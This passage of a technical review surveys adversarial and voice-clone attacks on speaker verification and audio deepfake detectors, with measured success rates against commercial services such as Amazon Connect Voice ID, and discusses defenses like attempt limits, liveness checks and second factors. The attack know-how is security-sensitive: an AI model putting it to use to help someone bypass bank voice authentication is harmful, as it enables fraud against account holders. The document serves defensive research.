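Some distortions fool countermeasures even though nobody optimized them to do so. In *Measuring the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detection under Real-World Corruption*, Li, Chen and Wei (2025) tested ten detectors on audio altered by 18 kinds of noise, editing and compression. They concentrated on distortions that left the sound quality acceptable. On clean recordings, nine of the detectors had EERs below 1.3%.

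Most detectors were robust to noise but not to pitch shifts, speed changes or compression. Neural codecs were especially harmful. An echo with a 0.1-second delay reduced the accuracy of a Wave2Vec2-based detector to 55.8%, while a Whisper-based detector kept about 90%. Larger models were more robust, with diminishing returns. Fine-tuning the best detector on four difficult distortions improved it further.

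The codec result also matters for purifiers, because a neural codec in front of a verifier can disrupt a perturbation but may also erase the traces the countermeasure needs. An operator who purifies speech for the verifier should probably give the countermeasure the original recording. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection (2026)* applies purification to deepfake detectors themselves.

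Random distortions are a weaker test than a search for the most damaging ones. *DeePen* (2025) tested detectors with 17 signal-processing attacks and then retrained one detector on them. Retraining on a single attack sometimes helped against others that seemed unrelated. *Proteus* (Müller, Bukkapatnam and Ahmed, 2026) describes a program that automates the search at Resemble AI, a speech synthesis company. The program tries sequences of everyday processing, such as compression followed by reverberation, against the company's own detector. It found sequences that reliably reversed the detector's verdict while keeping the speech intelligible and the speaker recognizable. The company retrains the detector on the program's findings and can then repeat the search on the new version.

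An attacker can run a similar search. *Spectral Masking and Interpolation Attack (SMIA) (2025)* describes a black-box attack that fooled RawNet2 in 96.3% of attempts on ASVspoof 2019 data, and two other countermeasures in 95.0% and 87.0%. All three countermeasures are several years old.

### Bounding the risk from random changes

Kushnir, Kozodae and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Voice Anti-Spoofing Models*, tried to replace such tests with a guarantee. Their method, PV-VASM, considers a transformation φ with a random setting θ, such as a pitch shift of between −6 and 6 semitones. For a recording x that the countermeasure h classifies correctly, it estimates an upper bound on

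$$P_\theta\big[h(\phi(x,\theta)) \neq h(x)\big]$$

This is the probability that a randomly chosen setting changes the decision. A guarantee against an attacker would have to cover every setting. Suppose a countermeasure fails only for pitch shifts between 3.00 and 3.01 semitones. A random shift falls in that range less than once in 1,000 tries, so a bound of 0.1% on this probability would be correct, but an attacker who finds the gap can use a shift of 3.005 semitones and succeed every time.

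The difference is even larger for additive perturbations. Random noise spread over 64,000 samples has about 1/253 of its length in any one direction, whereas an attacker can put the whole perturbation in the direction that changes the decision. Randomized smoothing gives a worst-case guarantee, but only because the system decides by a vote over noisy copies of the input. PV-VASM, by contrast, leaves the countermeasure unchanged and needs only its outputs.

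For a genuine recording, let Z be the probability of "genuine" that the countermeasure assigns after a random transformation. It makes an error when Z falls below one half. The Chernoff inequality limits how often that happens:

$$P(Z < \tfrac{1}{2}) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[e^{tZ}\big]\, e^{-t/2} \qquad \text{for any } t < 0$$

PV-VASM draws k batches of n settings and averages the right-hand side over each batch. It takes the largest average, usually divides it by 0.9 as a safety margin, and chooses the t that gives the lowest result. The bound can be far above the true risk. If Z is 0.9 for 999 settings in 1,000 and 0.3 for the other, the true error rate is 0.1%, but the bound is about 2%.

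Kushnir and colleagues tested a countermeasure that combines wav2vec 2.0 with AASIST on 300 recordings from ASVspoof 5. The table shows the share of recordings for which the method certified an error probability below 0.1% or below 5%.

| Random transformation | Below 0.1% | Below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Volume change, −10 to 10 dB | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| Low-pass filter, cutoff 2.5 to 3 kHz | 98.3% | 99.0% |
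| Volume change, −10 to 20 dB | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| Speed change, factor 0.75 to 1.35 | 82.3% | 89.0% |
| Pitch shift, −6 to 6 semitones | 61.3% | 62.3% |
| Volume change, low-pass filter and noise | 59.0% | 68.0% |
| Background noise, 15 to 30 dB | 35.3% | 46.0% |
| Room reverberation | 8.3% | 11.0% |

A low share doesn't prove that the countermeasure is fragile. The researchers acknowledge that a loose bound and poor robustness can be hard to tell apart, and the noise test used only 6,000 draws per recording instead of 20,000.

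The certificates also depend on statistical assumptions. The researchers set the method's error probability at one in a million and certified some recordings for a risk below 0.001%. But if one setting in 10,000 fooled the countermeasure, 20,000 random draws would miss all such settings about 14% of the time, and the method could then certify a risk ten times too low. Its error formula uses an estimate of how much the outputs vary, which doesn't reflect settings that were never drawn. The formula also assumes that t was fixed in advance, but the program chooses t from the same draws.

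PV-VASM can treat a speech generator as the random transformation, with randomly chosen texts and voices. It then gives an upper bound on the share of the generator's output that the countermeasure accepts as genuine. The next table lists these bounds before and after the researchers fine-tuned the countermeasure on a tenth of each generator's recordings.

| Speech generator | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
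|---|---|---|
| Vosk | 13.5% | 6.9% |
| Finevoice | 14.5% | 7.2% |
| ElevenLabs | 33.1% | 20.0% |
| F5 | 40.2% | 23.2% |
| Silero | 50.3% | 5.8% |
| CosyVoice | 52.4% | 26.6% |

After fine-tuning, only the bound for F5 met the one-in-a-million confidence requirement, so the other improvements are less certain. The bounds also describe a typical recording from each generator, but an attacker can make many recordings and look for one that passes. If each recording had an independent 5% chance of fooling the countermeasure, at least one in a batch of 50 would succeed about 92% of the time.

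## Tests over loudspeakers, telephone lines and commercial services

In most tests so far, the verifier received the attacked audio as a digital file. An attacker standing in front of a smart speaker or calling a bank has less control, because the sound passes through loudspeakers, rooms, microphones and codecs. The service may also ask for a random phrase or lock the account after a few failures.

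### What a room or a telephone line does to a perturbation

A loudspeaker plays some frequencies more strongly than others. The sound reaches the microphone directly and again after bouncing off the walls, and the microphone colors it once more. To a first approximation, the whole path acts as a filter h plus some background noise n:

$$y = h * (x+\delta) + n = h * x + h * \delta + n$$

The filter changes the balance between frequencies in the same way for the speech and the perturbation. If an echo is as loud as the direct sound and arrives half a millisecond later, it cancels a 1,000 Hz tone and doubles the amplitude of a 2,000 Hz tone. Verifiers usually still work because their developers train them on voices recorded in many rooms, but a perturbation fitted to one exact waveform may stop working. Background noise can also mask the perturbation, as the noise in the added-noise defense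 does.

A traditional telephone line carries 8,000 samples per second, so anything the attacker adds above 4 kHz disappears. The codec discards further detail, and the network may lose or delay parts of the signal.

An attacker can allow for these losses by pushing the score further past the threshold, but this usually takes a louder perturbation, which is easier to hear. In the 2019 FAKEBOB listening test, 54% of participants thought that recordings that still worked after playback came from a different speaker than the original, compared with about 30% for recordings that stopped working. The attacker can instead use expectation over transformation (EOT) to compute a perturbation that works on average over many simulated rooms and devices.

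In *Room for Error*, a study of voice-control systems, Cullen, Marchant and colleagues (2026) attribute gaps in the understanding of such attacks partly to the difficulty of running large-scale physical experiments. The available experiments on speaker verification cover only a few of the possible conditions.

### The AdvSV recordings

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) built *AdvSV*, a public dataset of attacks played through real loudspeakers. They used a quarter of the different-speaker trials in the VoxCeleb1 test list to attack four verifiers with 20 steps of PGD. They played the results through three loudspeakers, costing about $50, $90 and $300, and recorded them with three phones costing between $310 and $900. This produced 314,496 recordings.

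In some attacks, the researchers had full knowledge of the verifier. In others, they computed one perturbation to fool three verifiers and used it against the fourth. The ranges in the table cover the nine combinations of loudspeaker and phone.

| Verifier | Full knowledge, digital file | Full knowledge, after playback | Transfer, digital file | Transfer, after playback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECAPA-TDNN | 100% | 99.7–100% | 62.3% | 45.8–54.3% |
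| ResNet | 100% | 99.6–100% | 62.5% | 49.7–58.2% |
| x-vector | 100% | 98.7–100% | 79.5% | 55.5–71.9% |
| RawNet3 | 98.9% | 17.2–31.9% | 86.0% | 67.9–84.1% |

Playback hardly affected the full-knowledge attacks on three of the verifiers, and transferred attacks still succeeded about half the time or more. The low success rates of full-knowledge attacks on RawNet3, which works directly on the waveform, reflect a weak attack rather than a resistant verifier. Transferred attacks, made without access to RawNet3, did far better, and an attacker with full knowledge could use the same recordings. Wang and colleagues attribute the low rates to the fixed number of attack steps, which was too small for this verifier.

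The conditions favored the attacker. The researchers worked in a soundproof studio with the phone 30 centimeters from the loudspeaker. At three meters, the direct sound would be about 20 dB weaker, while the reflections in an ordinary room would be almost as loud as at 30 centimeters. The perturbations could also be large, since a single PGD step could change each sample by 0.004, twice FAKEBOB's usual limit for the whole attack.

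### A detector that recognized the loudspeaker

Wang and colleagues also tested a detector that regenerates each recording with a vocoder, subtracts the result from the original, and checks whether the remainder resembles that of genuine speech. They varied which recordings had been played through a loudspeaker.

| Genuine speech | Recordings to detect | Detection EER |
|---|---|---|
| Original files | Unattacked speech after playback | 6.66% |
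| Original files | PGD attacks after playback | 3.49% |
| Original files | PGD attacks as digital files | 66.73% |
| After playback | PGD attacks after playback | 33.53% |

The detector recognized playback well, with or without a perturbation. It performed poorly when both groups had gone through a loudspeaker or neither had. In the last row, the EER ranged from 2.27% to 65.13% depending on the devices used.

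Such a detector could still protect a smart speaker, because legitimate users speak to the device directly and an attacker normally needs a loudspeaker. It would not, however, protect a bank if an attacker feeds a digital file straight into a call.

### Perturbations computed for playback

*An Initial Investigation of Neural Replay Simulator for Over-the-Air Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) had already found that simulating playback during the attack makes it more successful. Wang, Lei and colleagues tested the idea on a larger scale in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025). Their AdvSV 2.0 dataset contains about 630,000 attacked recordings made from audiobook readings by 5,669 speakers. It uses the same loudspeakers, phones and studio conditions as the first dataset.

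The simulator is a neural network that predicts how a recording will sound after a particular loudspeaker plays it and a particular phone records it. In the ordinary attack, PGD stops as soon as the digital file fools the verifier, often with only a thin margin. The new attack starts from simulated playback and continues until the recording also passes after another simulated playback. Success rates after real playback, averaged over the nine device combinations, were:

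| Verifier and attacker | Ordinary attack | With simulated playback |
|---|---|---|
| RawNet3, full knowledge | 33.5% | 66.9% |
| RawNet3, transfer from three other verifiers | 79.5% | 80.8% |
| ECAPA-TDNN, full knowledge | 100% | 100% |
| ECAPA-TDNN, transfer from three other verifiers | 57.8% | 75.8% |

The attack on RawNet3 is still weaker with full knowledge than without it, so an informed attacker could achieve more than 66.9%. In the published algorithm, the simulator affects where the search starts and when it stops, but the gradient doesn't pass through it. Computing the gradient through the simulator as well would probably work better. The perturbation limit was 0.01 per sample, five times FAKEBOB's.

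Wang and colleagues detected these attacks with a network trained only on genuine speech, using wav2vec 2.0 features. The network learns the region where genuine speech normally lies and flags anything outside it. It doesn't use verification scores, so it can be run without knowing which verifier the attacker targeted. Its EER was 11.2%, compared with 19.8% for a vocoder-based detector that measures how far the verification score shifts.

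At the threshold the researchers chose, the new detector missed 11.2% of attacks. It wrongly flagged 2.6% of genuine audiobook recordings and 19.9% of genuine YouTube recordings, although its training data included YouTube speech. Calls to a bank vary in noise and equipment, as YouTube recordings do, so a bank would need to measure the false alarm rate on its own calls.

Playback may also explain part of this detector's success. About 93% of the recordings in the dataset had gone through a loudspeaker, while the genuine test speech had not. The researchers report neither a comparison with replayed genuine speech, which had exposed the 2023 detector's weakness, nor a test against an attack designed to evade the new detector.

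### Commercial voice authentication

In 2019, FAKEBOB had a 99% success rate on both open-source and commercial systems, and some of its recordings also worked when played aloud. But the attack needs thousands of queries, which a bank that locks accounts after a few failures wouldn't allow. In *High-performance Audio Adversarial Attacks Guided by Speaker Information*, Chen, Huang and Huang (2026) altered only the speaker-related part of a recording and reported fairly high success rates on four speaker recognition models and three commercial services.

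In *Breaking Security-Critical Voice Authentication* (2023), Kassis and Hengartner tested a stricter setting. The user must repeat a random phrase within seconds, the system returns only "accept" or "reject", and it blocks further attempts after three or six failures. To be accepted, a recording must pass a verifier, a countermeasure and a speech recognizer that checks the words.

One attack starts with a clone of the victim's voice and uses general-purpose audio processing to remove typical traces of synthesis. A small adversarial perturbation, computed on a stand-in verifier, is only one part of the attack. The attack needs no queries to the target system and takes about four seconds per attempt, but making the clone requires about 15 minutes of the victim's speech.

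The researchers used 474 cloned recordings of 48 people. One of the verifiers was Amazon Connect Voice ID, a service for call centers, which had no countermeasure at the time. It accepted 69.15% of the unmodified clones and 65.3% of the modified ones. An attacker who had a good clone therefore didn't need a perturbation to get past it.

For the full system, Kassis and Hengartner paired Voice ID with open-source countermeasures. The table shows a selection of the estimated success rates.

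| Countermeasure added to Voice ID | Unmodified clone, six attempts | Modified clone, three attempts | Modified clone, six attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCNN | 3.78% | 4.90% | 9.55% |
| RawDARTS | 5.05% | 8.10% | 15.55% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 8.67% | 8.62% | 16.49% |
| AASIST | 5.05% | 30.21% | 51.30% |
| SSNet | 8.67% | 78.83% | 95.52% |

The countermeasures stopped most ordinary clones, but some failed badly against modified ones. When the countermeasures were combined with other verifiers, the highest attack success rate within six attempts was above 99%.

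These rates are calculated, not measured through repeated attempts on a live account. The researchers multiplied the share of recordings that passed both the verifier and the countermeasure by 86%, the average share that two commercial speech recognizers transcribed correctly in a test of 25 recordings. They assumed that attempts succeed independently of one another. With the wav2vec countermeasure, a single attempt had about a 3% chance of success. If the same few victims' clones passed every time and the rest never did, six attempts would succeed in about 3% of cases instead of 16.49%.

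After the researchers reported their findings, Amazon added a countermeasure to Voice ID. They left testing it to future work.

### The same attack over the telephone

Kassis and Hengartner then sent the 474 recordings through real telephone calls and ran countermeasures on the received audio. The next table shows the share of the recordings that each countermeasure accepted as genuine on a single attempt.

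| Countermeasure | Modified clone, app | Unmodified clone, telephone | Modified clone, telephone |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | 11.6% | 1.52% | 6.03% |
| AASIST | 24.89% | 8.67% | 26.54% |
| Res2Net | 15.82% | 10.52% | 30.70% |
| MCG | 65.82% | 10.95% | 32.46% |

The telephone line halved the attack's success against two of these countermeasures but made it almost twice as successful against Res2Net. A line can remove the attacker's changes, but it can also remove the traces of synthesis that a countermeasure relies on. The wav2vec system, trained on noisy speech and designed for telephone audio, did best. The researchers suggest combining such a countermeasure with simulated telephone compression in banking apps too.

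They also tested a countermeasure that ignores everything above 4 kHz. It accepted 0.63% of unmodified clones but 11.18% of modified ones, so restricting the frequency range did not remove the weakness.

### Impersonation from scores alone

*Scores Know Bob's Voice* (Hwang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied an attacker who has no recording of the victim but can see the verifier's similarity scores. The attack generates new speech instead of adding a small perturbation to an existing recording, so a listener may notice that the voice is unfamiliar or synthetic.

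Hwang and colleagues search over voices, using a speech generator trained so that its settings correspond closely to speaker embeddings, whereas FAKEBOB searches over every sample of a waveform. They tested two versions of the attack on five English-language verifiers. The table gives success rates, with the average number of scored queries in parentheses.

| Method | Threshold at the EER | Stricter threshold |
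|---|---|---|
| Direct search over the waveform | 100% (6,300) | 100% (13,600) |
| Repeated search over voices | 100% (300) | 100% (800) |
| Fixed set of queries, then one attempt | 62–92% (50) | 17–60% (50) |

The last method works because each cosine score shows how far the enrolled embedding points in one direction. An attacker can therefore use a few dozen scores to approximate a voice they have never heard. The stricter threshold considerably reduced the method's success, and a bank would probably choose one like it.

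By early 2025, major providers had restricted academic testing of their speaker verification services. The researchers asked to test commercial services but did not get permission, so all their targets were publicly available models. In a small experiment, one deepfake detector flagged the speech they produced less often than speech from an ordinary generator. They did not try to bypass a liveness check.

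### Hiding scores and limiting attempts

Hiding the scores hinders FAKEBOB and the attacks by Hwang and colleagues. It doesn't stop attacks that use only accept-or-reject decisions, but the one in their comparison needs at least 10,000 queries. Transferred perturbations and modified clones don't need scores.

Displaying only "accept" or "reject" may not hide the system's scores. A cloud service may still send the score to the app, where an attacker can intercept it. If the comparison runs on a phone that the attacker controls, the attacker can read the score from memory. An operator therefore has to keep both the comparison and the score on its own server.

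A limit of six failed attempts would stop even the 50-query attack, provided the server counts every scored recording as an attempt. The limit does less against attacks prepared elsewhere. In the wav2vec example above, lowering the limit from six to three reduces the estimated success rate from 16.49% to 8.62%. An attacker who made three attempts on each of 100 accounts would still expect to get into eight or nine, so the operator also needs to look for patterns across accounts, such as many failures from the same telephone number or device.

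Strict limits can also lock out rightful users, and an attacker can cause this by failing on purpose. A temporary delay or a switch to another authentication method does less harm than a permanent lock.

Asking the speaker to say a random phrase blocks recordings prepared in advance, but it does little against an attacker who can generate the phrase in the victim's voice within seconds, as Kassis and Hengartner did.

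### Liveness checks and a second factor

Liveness checks test whether a person is speaking at that moment. *Your Microphone Array Retains Your Identity* (2025) describes a check that uses a smart speaker's multiple microphones. It mainly targets replayed recordings, but the researchers also tested it on VMask, an adversarial attack on speaker verification. Because the check relies on signs of live speech, it may also catch perturbations unlike those tested.

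In *J-SPAW2*, a Japanese collection of replayed and synthetic speech, Shiota, Horie and colleagues (2026) found that countermeasures became less accurate when the playback was quiet and far from the microphone. A microphone-based check can't protect a bank from audio that never passes through the microphone. Kassis and Hengartner describe an attacker who injects sound into the app on a modified phone or places the call from a computer.

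A person can review the recording after a customer disputes a transaction. In a listening test by Kassis and Hengartner, participants said a modified clone and a genuine recording came from different speakers in 50% of cases, compared with 30% for unmodified clones. Such a review may help an investigation, but it would miss many clones and comes too late to stop the payment.

A second factor, such as a security key or a code generated on the customer's phone, impedes perturbations, clones and replayed recordings alike, because no change to the audio can supply it. The case for it rests on this reasoning, since the attack experiments did not test it. The protection fails if the attacker also obtains the second factor. Kassis and Hengartner assume, for example, that an attacker can trick a customer into revealing the PIN needed to install a banking app. A key that never leaves the customer's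 device is harder to obtain this way than a code the customer can read out.

### Current use and documented fraud

Voice authentication became common in banking before good voice clones were easy to make. In 2023, Kassis and Hengartner listed Citibank and First Direct among the banks using it, and quoted the marketing claim "No one else has a voice just like you". Microsoft has since scheduled its Azure speaker recognition service to retire on September 30, 2025, and Amazon has scheduled support for Connect Voice ID to end on May 20, 2026. Banks can still buy voice authentication systems from specialist vendors or run their own.

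The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the current revision of its *Digital Identity Guidelines* in 2025. The guidelines allow a biometric only as part of multi-factor authentication, together with something the user physically possesses, so a matching voice alone is not enough. They are written for US federal agencies, but banks can choose to follow them.

In a case reported in 2019, fraudsters used a clone of a chief executive's voice on the telephone to persuade the head of a British energy company to transfer about €220,000. That call deceived a person, but in February 2023 a reporter for *Vice* used a cloned voice to pass a bank's automated check on the reporter's own account.

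The studies of adversarial perturbations describe experiments, and none documents a theft that used a perturbation. Criminals may have little reason to use perturbations if an ordinary voice clone works, as it did in more than two-thirds of the attempts on Voice ID. But such thefts could also go unrecognized, because a bank investigating a fraudulent call may find only a recording that its verifier accepted. The bank would need the original audio or a reliable detector to tell whether someone had added a perturbation.
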